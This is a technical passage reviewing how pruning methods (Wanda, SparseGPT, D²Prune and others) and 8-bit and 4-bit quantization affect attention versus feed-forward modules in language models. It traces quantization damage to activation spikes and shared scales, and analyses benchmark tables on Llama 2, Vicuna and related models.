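Wanda and SparseGPT, both from 2023, are still standard baselines. Both score weights using sample text and apply the same sparsity to every matrix, so differences in scale between matrices don't affect how much of each is pruned.

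Wanda multiplies the absolute value of each weight by the norm of its input, a measure of how large that input is across the sample:

score = |w| × ‖x‖

Within each row of the matrix, Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores and leaves the others unchanged. For the earlier row 0.42, −0.07, 0.15, −0.90, 0.03, −0.28, with a third input of 10 and all others equal to 1, the scores are 0.42, 0.07, 1.50, 0.90, 0.03 and 0.28. At 50% sparsity, Wanda keeps 0.15 and deletes −0.28, while magnitude pruning does the reverse. The row's output is 0.70 before pruning, 1.02 after Wanda and −0.76 after magnitude pruning.

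SparseGPT also adjusts the weights that remain. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *D²Prune*, trace its mathematics to a method from 1993, Optimal Brain Surgeon. Let X hold the inputs from the sample text, and let H = XXᵀ, a table of how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. Deleting weight number q means changing it by −w_q. The best possible change to all the weights in the row, and the squared error that remains after it, are:

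δw = −w_q / (H⁻¹)_qq × (column q of H⁻¹)

error = w_q² / (H⁻¹)_qq

The method deletes the weights whose removal leaves the smallest error after the remaining weights are adjusted, then applies that adjustment. For example, suppose two weights, 0.3 and 0.5, have inputs that tend to rise and fall together, so that H has 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Deleting the first weight without changing the second gives a squared error of 0.09. The formula raises the second weight from 0.5 to 0.74, which partly compensates for the deleted weight and reduces the error to about 0.03.

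If the inputs were unrelated, H would be zero off the diagonal. Adjusting the remaining weights would then not reduce the error from removing w_q, which would be w_q² times the squared norm of its input. This is the square of Wanda's score. Wanda is therefore a version of SparseGPT that ignores the relations between inputs and needs less computation.

*D²Prune* modifies this approach by adding a term to the score for the difference between the inputs in the sample text and those the model later receives. It also treats attention separately. According to Xiong and colleagues, adjusting the query, key and value matrices flattens the attention scores, which normally favor a few tokens, whereas adjusting none of them lets errors build up from layer to layer. Their method therefore leaves one of the three unadjusted, choosing the one whose exclusion gives the lowest perplexity.

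In Llama 2 7B at 70% sparsity, perplexity was 81.6 with none of the three matrices adjusted, 23.5 with all three adjusted, and 21.1 with all but the value matrix adjusted. The choice of the value matrix doesn't fit the explanation well, because values aren't used to compute the attention scores of their own module. Still, the experiment supports the idea that errors in attention need different treatment from errors elsewhere.

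### Accuracy at 50% to 80% sparsity

Xiong and colleagues compared four methods at the same sparsity in the same models. The fourth, Pruner-Zero, scores weights using gradients, which measure how much the model's error responds to a small change in a weight. These are the accuracies for Llama 2 7B:

| | 50% sparsity | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Winogrande** | | | | |
| SparseGPT | 69.9 | 65.7 | 57.1 | 48.6 |
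| Wanda | 68.2 | 65.1 | 52.3 | 50.7 |
| Pruner-Zero | 68.0 | 62.8 | 51.1 | 50.1 |
| D²Prune | 70.2 | 66.5 | 60.3 | 50.3 |
| **BoolQ** | | | | |
| SparseGPT | 76.5 | 73.4 | 65.1 | 45.9 |
| Wanda | 76.5 | 66.4 | 42.3 | 37.8 |
| Pruner-Zero | 72.8 | 65.2 | 45.3 | 37.8 |
| D²Prune | 76.6 | 73.0 | 66.8 | 61.2 |

At 50% sparsity, the methods differ by about two points on Winogrande, which is not much more than the sampling error. At 70% the range is nine points, with the D²Prune model still ten points above the majority baseline and the Pruner-Zero model less than one point above it. At 80% every method has fallen to the level of guessing. The choice of method therefore matters most at intermediate sparsity, after pruning has begun to do serious damage but before accuracy falls to chance.

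BoolQ scores need careful interpretation because a model can get some of them by giving the same answer every time. The 37.8% that two methods reach at 80% sparsity is what a model would score by always answering "no". Xiong and colleagues report that pruning half of the weights of OPT-125M, a small and much older model, raised its BoolQ accuracy by 12%, and they suggest that pruning removed noise. But the pruned model's score of 62.17% is what it would get by always answering "yes", so it probably did not become better at reading.

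Larger models tolerate more pruning. With SparseGPT at 70% sparsity, Llama 2 70B still scores 75.7% on Winogrande, while Llama 2 7B scores 57.1%. Newer models of similar size can be more fragile. With Wanda at 60% sparsity, Llama 2 7B scores 65.1% and the later Llama 3 8B scores 59.0%. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, 60% sparsity raises perplexity from 8.6 to 12.7 with SparseGPT and to 14.5 with Wanda.

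Those comparisons leave out magnitude pruning, the rule used in the 2023 module test. *PATCH* (Hourri, Mozaffari and Dehnavi, 2025) tests it at 50% sparsity in the 2:4 pattern and averages accuracy over eight tasks, including PIQA and Winogrande. On Llama 2 7B, magnitude pruning scores 43.4%, not far behind SparseGPT's 45.1%. On Llama 3.1 8B the gap is much wider, with magnitude pruning at 35.9% and SparseGPT at 45.5%, while the unpruned model scores 60.3%. If the 2023 test were repeated on a newer model with magnitude pruning alone, the results would therefore reflect the weakness of the rule as much as the modules themselves.

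### Separate sparsity levels for attention and feed-forward modules

Several newer methods prune attention and feed-forward modules at different rates. Most are structured, meaning they remove whole attention heads and whole feed-forward channels. A channel is one inner dimension of a feed-forward module, together with the weights that lead into and out of it. Experiments with these methods provide better evidence on whether attention is more sensitive to pruning than feed-forward modules are.

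*Probe Pruning* (2025) compared pruning attention heads with pruning feed-forward modules at equal percentages. At 20%, the losses were similar. At 60%, perplexity rose to 33.5 after attention pruning, compared with 21.1 after feed-forward pruning. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, was 42.2% after attention pruning and 55.3% after feed-forward pruning. *MultiPruner* (2025) kept the overall pruning target for Llama 2 7B at 22% and varied how much of the pruning fell on each module. Its results also indicate that attention heads are more sensitive to pruning, although pruning too many feed-forward channels did harm as well.

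*NIRVANA* (Ai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared removing attention heads with removing feed-forward channels in Llama 3.1 8B, based on the number of weights left. Each weight's score was the weight multiplied by the gradient of the model's output, which estimates how much the output would change without that weight. The scores were then added up within each head or channel. Removing only heads made the model collapse at moderate sparsity. Removing only feed-forward channels worked better until about 4.1 billion of the original 8.0 billion weights remained.

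This comparison favors the feed-forward modules partly because they are so much larger. Kwek and Yin (2025), in *COMPACT*, give a formula for the attention weights that allows for grouped-query attention, where L is the number of blocks, D the model's width, and H the number of query heads per key-value head:

attention weights = 2LD²(1 + 1/H)

For Llama 3.1 8B, with L = 32, D = 4096 and H = 4, this gives 1.34 billion attention weights, compared with 5.64 billion feed-forward weights. Ai and colleagues mark 7.2 billion remaining weights as a second reference point in their plot. Reaching it by pruning only attention requires deleting about 62% of all attention weights, whereas pruning only feed-forward modules until the model has 4.1 billion weights left requires deleting about 70% of theirs. If attention-only pruning breaks down at 7.2 billion, the two kinds of module fail at fairly similar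 percentages, and attention is far more sensitive only when measured per weight removed.

Some attention heads are still dispensable. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) learned which parts of LLaMA-7B to remove. At 20% sparsity it kept most heads, but at 50% it removed heads much more selectively and the remaining capacity was concentrated in fewer heads, which suggests substantial redundancy in attention. A method that finds the redundant heads can therefore prune attention quite heavily, but one that removes the wrong heads will damage the model even at low sparsity.

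Ranking heads and channels in one list brings back the problem of scale, because their scores need not be comparable. *From Local to Global* (2025) normalizes loss-based scores block by block. Ai and colleagues instead fix the ratio γ between the two pruning rates. With overall sparsity v and with A and F for the numbers of attention and feed-forward weights, the rates are:

v_attention = v(A + F) / (A + γF)

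v_feed-forward = γ × v_attention

If γ is 2 and the target for LLaMA-7B is 30%, the method prunes the attention modules by 18% and the feed-forward modules by 36%. Ai and colleagues derive γ from the expected influence of each kind of module on the output. When they removed half of Llama 3.1 8B in whole heads and channels, perplexity was 48.9 with their value and 102.0 with γ = 1, which prunes both kinds of module at the same rate. Even with their value, Winogrande accuracy fell from 73.6% to 54.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

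*Prune, Update and Trim* adapts a formula that gives attention more protection the smaller it is. With target sparsity s, the share of key-value heads to prune is approximately:

s^(F / 1.5A)

For Llama 3.1 8B, the exponent is 2.8. After rounding to whole layers, the method removes no key-value heads at a target of 20%, 16% of them at a target of 50%, and 75% at a target of 90%. The rest of the pruning has to come from the feed-forward modules. In LLaMA-7B, where attention has a larger share of the weights, the same formula would remove 41% at a target of 50%.

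Kwek and Yin go furthest and do not prune attention at all. Their method removes rare tokens from the vocabulary and prunes feed-forward channels, keeping those with the largest squared activations on common tokens. They leave attention intact mainly because it differs from one model family to the next, while feed-forward modules are nearly standard, so the same code works on every family and the result is still an ordinary transformer. At 35% pruning, their small models perform about as well as models pruned by competing methods at 20%. This result is consistent with attention being more sensitive to pruning, but it does not test that idea, because they did not compare their method with an equally good one that prunes attention.

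*PATCH* comes closer to a direct test because it learns how to allocate sparsity across the model. Hourri and colleagues divide every matrix into tiles of 128 × 128 weights. Each tile either stays whole or takes the 2:4 pattern, which deletes half of its weights. Training adjusts only these choices and, in smaller models, the pattern within each tile, while the weights stay fixed. The training objective combines the usual error in predicting text with a penalty for missing the overall sparsity target. Since all tiles are the same size, training in effect searches for the tiles where deleting a given number of weights does the least harm.

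In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, the method placed most of the sparsity in the feed-forward matrices and treated attention as more critical. This is good evidence that the shared magnitude threshold did not cause the 2023 ranking, at least when the comparison is per weight. At 45% overall sparsity, flexible allocation also improved perplexity to 14.6, from 15.2 when every layer had to meet the same target.

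Hourri and colleagues tested a simple rule that left attention and the final blocks unpruned and applied the 2:4 pattern to the other feed-forward modules. In every model they tested, this rule gave lower accuracy than the learned allocation, even though its sparsity was comparable or lower. The learned allocation left the key and value matrices alone but pruned part of the query matrix, so removing some attention weights hurt accuracy less than removing the feed-forward weights that the simple rule pruned instead.

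## Quantizing attention and feed-forward modules separately

In the text-generating models, quantizing feed-forward modules to 8 bits reduced accuracy more than quantizing attention modules, the reverse of the pruning results. When Namburi and colleagues quantized only Vicuna-7B's attention modules, the model lost almost no accuracy. When they quantized only its feed-forward modules, it fell below the majority baseline on BoolQ and kept about half of its above-baseline accuracy on PIQA and Winogrande. This loss is surprisingly large, because 8-bit quantization usually does very little harm. The likely cause is a few extreme activations combined with a coarse method of choosing the scale. If so, the result is weaker evidence about feed-forward modules than it seems.

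### Vicuna and Flan-T5 at 8 bits

These are the accuracies for Vicuna-7B, with retention calculated from the majority baselines:

| | BoolQ | PIQA | Winogrande | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 62.1 | 50.4 | 50.4 | |
| Original model | 76.6 | 77.8 | 67.3 | 73.9 |
| Attention quantized | 76.5 | 76.7 | 67.8 | 73.7 |
| Feed-forward quantized | 54.4 | 65.6 | 58.3 | 59.4 |
| Retention, attention quantized | 99% | 96% | 103% | 99% |
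| Retention, feed-forward quantized | −53% | 55% | 47% | 16% |

After attention quantization, the number of correct answers changed by about 3 on BoolQ, 20 on PIQA and 6 on Winogrande, where the score went up. Reordering the inputs within a batch changed accuracy by up to about 1% in this setup, so all three changes could be noise.

The BoolQ score after feed-forward quantization could reflect either guessing or a shift toward answering "no". PIQA and Winogrande are easier to interpret because their correct answers are split almost evenly between the two options, so a bias toward one option has little effect on the score. On both tests, the model with quantized feed-forward modules still scores well above chance.

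Quantizing Vicuna's feed-forward modules lowered average accuracy by 14.5 points, compared with 0.2 points for its attention modules. The feed-forward modules hold twice as many weights, which can explain some of the difference but not all of it. Quantizing the feed-forward modules also lowered accuracy more in the Flan-T5 models, including Flan-T5-large, where they hold only about 1.4 times as many weights as the attention modules.

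Weight-only GPTQ did almost no harm at 8 bits, so the damage must come from how the 2023 experiment rounded its numbers.

### One scale for a whole batch

The published code of Namburi and colleagues uses dynamic quantization in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. This method rounds the weights to integers once, in advance. For each input to a weight matrix, the software calculates a scale from the input's range, uses it to round the input to integers, and multiplies these by the rounded weights.

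By default, the software picks one activation scale for the entire input. *(prototype) Graph Mode Dynamic Quantization on BERT* (Rao, 2020) prints the resulting operations for a batch of eight texts with 128 tokens each, where all 1,024 tokens share one scale.

The researchers' observation about batches suggests that they kept the method's default settings, though the instructions accompanying the 2023 code specify only the method, not its settings. If each token had its own scale, the other texts in a batch could affect a token's result only through side effects such as padding and the order of additions in the hardware. With a shared scale, an extreme value in one text changes the rounding of every other text in the batch, and reordering the inputs changes which texts share a scale.

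The defaults are coarse in two other ways. Each weight matrix also gets a single scale, according to PyTorch's *default_dynamic_qconfig*, and the activations may have had only 7 bits. The library code quoted in *Is dynamic quantization in fact doing weight dequant instead of activation quant*, a forum thread started by the user Chiao-Wei Hsu, turns on an option called "reduce_range". According to PyTorch's *torch.quantize_per_tensor_dynamic*, this option removes one bit to prevent overflow on some hardware. PyTorch's general guide, *Quantization*, recommends 7 bits on the library's standard software for x86 processors, the usual kind in servers.

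A shared scale is harmless as long as the numbers have similar sizes. Suppose, however, that one activation in the batch is 1,000 and the others are small. The symmetric 8-bit formula gives a step of

S = 1000 / 127 ≈ 7.9

and every value below about 3.9 in size becomes zero. PyTorch's grid runs from the smallest value to the largest and does not have to be symmetric. With all 8 bits it has 255 steps, so the step for the same input would be 3.9. With 7 bits it has 127 steps, which brings the step back to 7.9.

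Here is the effect on two tokens with three activations each:

| | Original values | One scale for both tokens | A scale for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token with the extreme value | 1000, 2.0, −3.0 | 1000, 0, 0 | 1000, 0, 0 |
| Ordinary token | 0.8, −2.4, 5.0 | 0, 0, 7.9 | 0.79, −2.40, 5.00 |

With a shared scale, the ordinary token loses nearly all its information because of a value in another token. If all the ordinary token's values were below 3.9, the weight matrix would receive and return only zeros. In a LLaMA-style feed-forward module, the residual addition would then pass the token on unchanged, as if the module were missing.

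### Activation spikes in gated feed-forward modules

Values this large occur almost only in feed-forward modules. *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs* (Yang, Kim and Kim, 2024) measured the largest input to each weight matrix in a range of models, using 512 samples of web text. In models with gated feed-forward modules, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, activation spikes appeared at the down-projections of some early and late blocks. The paper found no spikes in models with ungated feed-forward modules, such as OPT, Pythia and Falcon.

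*Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (Czakó, Kertész and Szénási, 2025) found the largest activation outliers in Llama 2 7B at the down-projections of the second and second-to-last blocks, where some activations exceeded 1,000. Attention had milder outliers, which affected the same few channels for every token.

The layout of a block helps explain the difference. Normalization keeps the inputs to the query, key, value, gate and up-projection matrices at a moderate size. The attention module's output matrix receives weighted averages of values, which can't be larger than the largest value averaged. The down-projection's input has no such limit, because it is the gate's output multiplied position by position by the up-projection's output. If the gate gives 30 and the up-projection gives 35 in the same position, the down-projection receives 1,050.

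The spikes are also confined to a few tokens in each input. Yang and colleagues found them on the start-of-sequence token, newlines and apostrophes, usually only at the first occurrence of each in the text. Almost every input therefore contains at least one token that can spoil a shared scale.

To test whether the spikes cause the damage, Yang and colleagues divided the largest activation scale of any token by the median scale for each module (here a single matrix, or several that share an input). A high ratio means that a few tokens have much larger scales than the rest. The team then quantized only the activations entering four modules at a time. In Llama 2 7B, quantizing the inputs to the four modules with the highest ratios raised perplexity from 7.37 to 11.77. Doing the same for four modules from the middle of the ranking raised it to 7.38, and for the four with the lowest ratios to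 7.40. In Mistral 7B, quantizing the inputs to the top four raised perplexity from 8.35 to 69.45.

Their main experiment quantized the whole model to 8 bits, with one scale per input for the activations and one per output channel for the weights. They then repeated it but kept activations at full precision in the modules whose ratio exceeded a threshold. These were 17 of the 128 modules in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, 6 of 160 in the 13-billion-weight model and 25 of 320 in the largest.

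| Llama 2 | Test | 16 bits | 8 bits throughout | 8 bits, high-ratio modules exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | PIQA | 78.2 | 72.8 | 78.0 |
| 7B | Winogrande | 69.5 | 63.7 | 68.4 |
| 13B | PIQA | 79.5 | 70.1 | 77.6 |
| 13B | Winogrande | 72.4 | 58.7 | 72.6 |
| 70B | PIQA | 81.5 | 74.1 | 81.2 |
| 70B | Winogrande | 80.4 | 68.0 | 78.1 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, leaving the activations of six modules unquantized restored all of the lost accuracy on Winogrande and most of it on PIQA. These modules still had 8-bit weights, so the recovery is due entirely to the activations.

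Spikes are therefore the best available explanation for the Vicuna result, but perhaps not a complete one. Vicuna lost 12.2 points on PIQA and 9.0 on Winogrande with only its feed-forward modules quantized, while Llama 2 7B lost 5.4 and 5.8 with everything quantized. Vicuna's extra loss could come from the 7-bit activations, from larger batches sharing a scale, or from differences between the models. Losses do vary between models, as the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 lost 9.4 and 13.7 points.

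Using a single scale for each weight matrix probably contributed less. In one of Yang and colleagues' repaired versions of Llama 2 7B, average accuracy over four tasks was 69.7% with a weight scale per output channel and 67.7% with one per matrix. Czakó and colleagues found no substantial outliers in the weights of Llama 2 7B.

Rounding the whole attention calculation to 8 bits adds very little to the loss of accuracy. The experiment probably left the multiplication of queries by keys and the averaging of values in floating point, because PyTorch's dynamic quantization applies to the weight matrices. When Yang and colleagues quantized those steps too, average accuracy went from 62.1% to 61.7% in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, from 55.3% to 55.4% in the 13-billion-weight model and from 66.9% to 66.8% in the largest.

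The explanation is plausible for Flan-T5 but less well supported. Flan-T5's feed-forward modules are gated, but the models Yang and colleagues measured were all decoder-only. Gemma 7B, the one model they tested with a GELU-based gate, recovered less fully than most of the others. They attribute this to its activation function.

### The same gap in BERT

Namburi and colleagues found that 8-bit quantization of the feed-forward modules also usually hurt the encoder-only models more than 8-bit quantization of the attention modules did. The exceptions were ALBERT-large and, on one part of LAMA, RoBERTa-base. BERT has no gate, so spikes produced by multiplying two lists cannot explain the gap in that model.

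Yang and colleagues cite a series of studies that found outliers in BERT and early GPT models, including a 2021 paper by Kovaleva and colleagues on "outlier dimensions" in BERT. In later models, ordinary outliers were typically large in the same dimensions for many tokens, whereas a spike affects only a few tokens. Both widen the range that a shared quantization scale has to cover.

However, a shared activation scale does not always harm BERT. Rao quantized a BERT model trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, went from 0.901 to 0.902. That model used a separate scale for each output channel of the weights, which is finer than the default. Rounding is also less likely to change the answer in this task, because the model chooses between only two options, whereas LAMA requires the correct word to rank above every other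 word in the vocabulary.

The feed-forward group in BERT and RoBERTa also seems to have included the attention module's output matrix, so the results for these encoder-only models neither confirm nor refute the explanation for Vicuna. They show that feed-forward modules can be more fragile than attention modules under this method even without a gate, but the experiment did not isolate the reasons.

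### Methods for handling outliers

Cutting off the extreme values can damage a model that depends on them. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) examines extreme values in the list of numbers that represents a token between blocks. Yang and colleagues found that such values tend to emerge together with the spikes, because the feed-forward module adds its large output to that list. When Owen and colleagues set the extreme values to zero in Llama 2 7B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.1 to 8,977. When they replaced the values with their average over many texts, perplexity stayed at 5.1, so the model depends on the values being large but not on their varying.

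Some newer models depend much less on these extreme values. The same deletion raised perplexity only from 6.1 to 6.2 in Phi-4 and from 9.8 to 10.2 in the smallest Gemma 3, though it ruined Llama 3.2. One version of OLMo 2 had no values extreme enough to delete. Repairs therefore generally preserve the large values and try to stop them from degrading the rest.

Yang and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy was negligible with a separate activation scale for each token, but processing was slower than with one scale per input. If a model loses almost no accuracy with all its modules quantized to 8 bits, it can't lose much from quantizing only the attention modules or only the feed-forward modules. Vicuna's large gap between the two should therefore almost disappear with per-token scales.

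**Mixed precision.** LLM.int8(), which Dettmers and colleagues introduced in 2022, separates the input channels that contain outliers from the rest. It multiplies the outlier channels by their weights at high precision, multiplies the remaining channels as 8-bit integers, and adds the two results:

XW = X_outlier W_outlier + X_rest W_rest

The sum is exact apart from the rounding in the second term, where no outlier can stretch the scale.

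**Moving the difficulty into the weights.** SmoothQuant divides each activation channel by a factor and multiplies the corresponding weights by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged. In the version that Czakó and colleagues used, the factor for channel j is

s_j = √(max|X_j| / max|W_j|)

If a channel's largest activation is 1,000 and its largest weight is 0.1, the factor is 100 and both maxima become 10. For an ordinary channel with a largest activation of 1 and the same weights, the factor is about 3.2 and both maxima become 0.32. Before this change, the 8-bit step of 7.9 rounded all of the ordinary channel's activations to zero. Afterwards the step is 10/127, or about 0.08, which gives the ordinary channel about four levels on either side of zero. This is still crude, and the weights now contain an outlier too.

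This may be why SmoothQuant alone did not help Llama 2 7B in Yang and colleagues' tests. With one activation scale per input, average accuracy over four tasks was 62.1% without SmoothQuant and 61.1% with it, compared with 69.6% for the unquantized model. Combining SmoothQuant with an exemption for the high-ratio modules raised accuracy to 69.7%. A related method, Outlier Suppression+, dealt with the spikes in the two larger Llama 2 models but not in the smallest. The original tests of both methods used LLaMA models with per-token scales, so these results show the limits of combining the methods with a coarse scale more than a failure of the methods.

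**Rotation.** A rotation method multiplies the activations by an orthogonal matrix R and the weights by its transpose. Since RRᵀ is the identity matrix, the output is again unchanged:

XW = (XR)(RᵀW)

The matrix R mixes all the channels, so that a large value in one of them becomes a moderate value in many. With d channels and a set of outliers o_i in one token, Czakó and colleagues show that the largest value after a rotation with a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size, is about

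Σ|o_i| / √d + |ε|

where ε stands for the token's ordinary values. The down-projection of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 input channels, so a single spike of 1,000 shrinks to about 9.5.

Rotation usually reduced the error more than scaling did, but at 4 bits it increased the error in the two down-projections with the biggest spikes. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a token has one spike of about 1,000, and its other values are typically about 0.2 in size and at most 0.8. After rotation, all 11,008 values are close to 9.5 or −9.5, and the largest is about 10.3. The 4-bit step is then 10.3/7, or about 1.5. The two levels nearest to 9.5 are 8.8 and 10.3, so the typical rounding error is about 0.7. Without rotation, the step is 143 and the small values all round to zero, so the typical error is about 0.2.

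Czakó and colleagues reduced this problem by scaling before rotating, which also spreads part of the spike over the weights. This combination gave the lowest error in most cases. They measured the error in the output of individual layers of one model on a 128-token sample, and did not test the effect on accuracy.

Because a spike usually appears only at the first occurrence of a token, Yang and colleagues placed a short prefix before every input to trigger the spikes early. For Llama 2 7B, the prefix is the beginning-of-sequence token, the word "all" and a period. The model processes the prefix once without quantization and stores the resulting keys and values. Later tokens can attend to these but no longer produce spikes. With one scale per input, this restored the model's accuracy to 76.4% on PIQA and 69.2% on Winogrande.

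The current 8-bit recipe in LLM Compressor, a toolkit for preparing models for deployment, applies SmoothQuant, uses GPTQ to round the weights with one scale per channel, and gives each token its own activation scale. The per-token scales avoid the coarse activation scale that probably ruined Vicuna's feed-forward modules.

### Rounding only the weights

Weight-only quantization does not quantize activations, so unusually large activations cannot enlarge the quantization scale. At 8 bits, quantizing all of a model's weights lowers accuracy very little, so the effects of quantizing attention and feed-forward modules separately are too small to rank with much confidence.

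For the same weights, the quantization step is 127/7, or about 18, times larger at 4 bits than at 8. Czakó and colleagues assume that the rounding error is uniformly distributed over one step, which gives it a variance of S²/12, where S is the step size. Under this assumption, the expected squared error is about 330 times larger at 4 bits, which is enough for differences between modules to become visible.

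Spikes can still matter here, because each activation multiplies the error in its weight. If rounding changes a weight by 0.01, an activation of 1 changes the output by 0.01 and a spike of 1,000 changes it by 10. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* derives a formula for the effect on the model's loss, the error that training minimizes. Under simplifying assumptions, the expected increase from changing the weights of input channel j is proportional to

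‖ΔW_j‖² × α_j

where ΔW_j is the change in those weights, and α_j is the average over all tokens of the squared activation times the squared gradient. The gradient measures how strongly the loss reacts to the layer's output for that token.

A channel that reaches 1,000 on one token in a thousand and is zero elsewhere has the same mean squared activation as a channel that is about 32 on every token. The first channel is therefore highly sensitive to rounding if the loss depends as much on the output for that token as for any other. It is much less sensitive if the loss hardly depends on that output, so activation size alone does not determine sensitivity. Spikes occur on opening markers and punctuation, and the gradients for these tokens could be quite unlike those for ordinary words.

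Quantizing either kind of module could plausibly reduce accuracy more. The feed-forward modules contain more weights, and their down-projections receive the largest inputs, but attention may amplify errors through the softmax. The 8-bit result for Vicuna doesn't show which kind is more sensitive, because the activations were rounded too. A direct test would quantize only the weights, one kind of module at a time, with the same number of bits and the same number of weights per scale.

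The outcome may also depend on the rounding method, just as the damage from pruning depends on the rule for choosing weights. AWQ enlarges the weights of channels with large inputs before rounding them, which reduces their relative error. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate, much as SparseGPT does when it deletes weights. Neither method uses gradients. In simulations in *Activation Sensitivity*, adding gradients to GPTQ cut the increase in loss by a factor of 3.2 at 4 bits and 2.8 at 3 bits. Those simulations did not use a real language model, but they suggest that a better rounding method could reduce the loss in one kind of module more than in the other.

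At 4 bits, the difference in accuracy between quantizing attention and quantizing the feed-forward modules is likely to be small. *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, a case study of the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.6 by the software company Quesma, concludes that 8 bits is a safe bet and that a good 4-bit version will probably be fine for users, though the point at which quality breaks down can vary with the task. If quantizing the whole model to 4 bits lowers accuracy by only a point or two, the difference between the modules may be too small to detect with Winogrande. It should be easier to measure at 3 bits, where the quantization step is 2.3 times as large as at 4 bits and the expected squared error is more than five times as large.

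## Pruning and quantizing together, and the part played by cross-attention

Engineers often both prune and quantize a model because the savings multiply. Deleting half of the weights and storing the rest in 8 bits instead of 16 leaves a quarter of the original data, plus a record of which weights remain. Namburi and colleagues applied both methods to one kind of module at a time. In the decoder-only models, compressing the feed-forward modules did more harm than compressing attention at both sparsity levels they tried, 20% and 40%. In the encoder-decoder models, compressing attention did more harm at 40%. The researchers attribute this reversal to cross-attention, but their accuracy figures also suggest a second cause.

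### The order of the two steps

The combined runs first set the smallest weights in the chosen modules to zero and then quantized those modules to 8 bits. Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization*, proved that this is the safer order for magnitude pruning when the largest value in a group sets the scale. Pruning never deletes that value, so the scale stays the same and the remaining weights round as they would have without pruning.

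Quantizing before pruning can make pruning delete the wrong weights. If two weights must be removed from the row 0.42, −0.07, 0.15, −0.90, 0.03, −0.28, pruning first deletes 0.03 and −0.07. But 4-bit quantization changes −0.07 to −0.129 and 0.15 to 0.129. The two then have the same magnitude, so a rule based only on magnitude may delete the 0.15 instead. In Llama 2 7B at 50% sparsity and 8 bits, perplexity was 6.94 with pruning first and 8.13 with quantization first. Harma and colleagues also trained the models further, in a slightly different way for each order, so the order may not account for the whole gap.

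In *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute that pruning should always come first. They propose applying the gentler method first and the harsher one last, since a gentle first step hardly changes the choices made in the second. Their experiments on Llama and Mistral models mostly fit this rule, though it can fail once a model has collapsed. When they pruned only 5% of the weights with SparseGPT, the order changed perplexity by 0.001 at 8 bits. At 4 bits, where quantization was much harsher than pruning, perplexity was 49.9 higher when they quantized first than when they pruned first.

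Under both rules, pruning comes first for Vicuna's feed-forward modules, because quantization did most of the damage there. The rules give different orders for its attention modules, where 40% pruning did far more damage than 8-bit quantization. The proof by Harma and colleagues covers methods very close to the simple ones in the 2023 study, so pruning first was a reasonable choice for both types of module.

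Rotation, one of the remedies for activation spikes, can interfere with pruning. Kim and colleagues pruned 40% of Llama 3 8B with SparseGPT and measured a perplexity of 8.5. When they rotated the model first, the same pruning gave 98.2. Rotation mixes the weights, so the pruning method selects different ones.

### Separating the two effects in Vicuna-7B

The combined score alone does not reveal which step did the damage. Subtracting it from the score for quantization alone gives an estimate of what pruning added:

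loss from pruning = accuracy when quantized − accuracy when pruned and quantized

These are the accuracies for the two decoder-only models, in percent:

| | Vicuna BoolQ | Vicuna PIQA | Vicuna Winogrande | WizardLM BoolQ | WizardLM PIQA | WizardLM Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6 | 77.8 | 67.3 | 78.4 | 76.2 | 66.5 |
| Attention, 8 bits | 76.5 | 76.7 | 67.8 | 78.4 | 75.1 | 66.4 |
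| Attention, 20% pruned, 8 bits | 71.3 | 76.2 | 66.3 | 75.1 | 74.8 | 66.2 |
| Attention, 40% pruned, 8 bits | 55.6 | 74.2 | 63.0 | 68.0 | 72.8 | 63.5 |
| Feed-forward, 8 bits | 54.4 | 65.6 | 58.3 | 60.0 | 66.5 | 58.8 |
| Feed-forward, 20% pruned, 8 bits | 53.5 | 62.0 | 56.1 | 61.4 | 65.6 | 57.4 |
| Feed-forward, 40% pruned, 8 bits | 45.0 | 62.6 | 53.7 | 55.5 | 63.7 | 58.2 |

Quantizing Vicuna's attention modules leaves BoolQ accuracy at 76.5%. Also pruning 40% of their weights lowers it to 55.6%, so almost all of the 21-point loss comes from pruning. For the feed-forward modules, quantization alone lowers accuracy to 54.4% and accounts for 22 of the 23 points lost when 20% of the weights are also pruned, which brings accuracy to 53.5%.

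The feed-forward modules were more sensitive in the combined runs mainly because 8-bit quantization hurt them so badly. If per-token scales removed most of that damage, attention would probably be the more sensitive module in those runs too.

Quantization had already pushed Vicuna below the majority baseline on BoolQ, so pruning the feed-forward modules could remove little measurable ability. Because of this floor effect, the small difference between 54.4% and 53.5% does not show that pruning them is harmless. The score can still fall if the model drifts further toward answering "no", which may have happened at 40% sparsity, where it dropped to 45.0%. PIQA is more informative because the quantized model was still 15 points above the baseline. Pruning lowered its PIQA accuracy by another 3.5 points at 20% sparsity and 3.0 at 40%, so the additional damage was real but modest.

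Subtraction has a second weakness, which is that the two errors need not simply add up. Harma and colleagues tested this by calculating the perplexity a model would have if they did:

expected = original + increase from quantization + increase from pruning

For Llama 2 7B at 50% sparsity and 8 bits, adding the separate increases from quantization (0.07) and pruning (1.19) to the original perplexity of 5.12 gives 6.38, but the measured value was 6.94. Subtracting the quantization-only perplexity of 5.19 would attribute an increase of 1.75 to pruning, although pruning alone caused only 1.19. The discrepancy varies a good deal. With the 2:4 pattern, the same model had a perplexity of 9.37, which exactly matches the sum of the separate effects.

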